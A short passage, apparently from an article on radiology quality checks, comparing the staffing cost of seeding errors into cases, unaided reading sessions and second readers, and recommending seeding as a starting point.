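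In a department of ten full-time radiologists, seeding errors into 2 per cent of cases would take about a fifth of one radiologist's time, plus the work of preparing the cases. Having every radiologist work unaided for half a day a week would affect a tenth of their work, and adding a second reader for every scan would require up to ten more radiologists. Seeding is therefore a sensible place to start. It also lets the department compare catch rates before and after it pays for a training course, a workload cap or a second reader.
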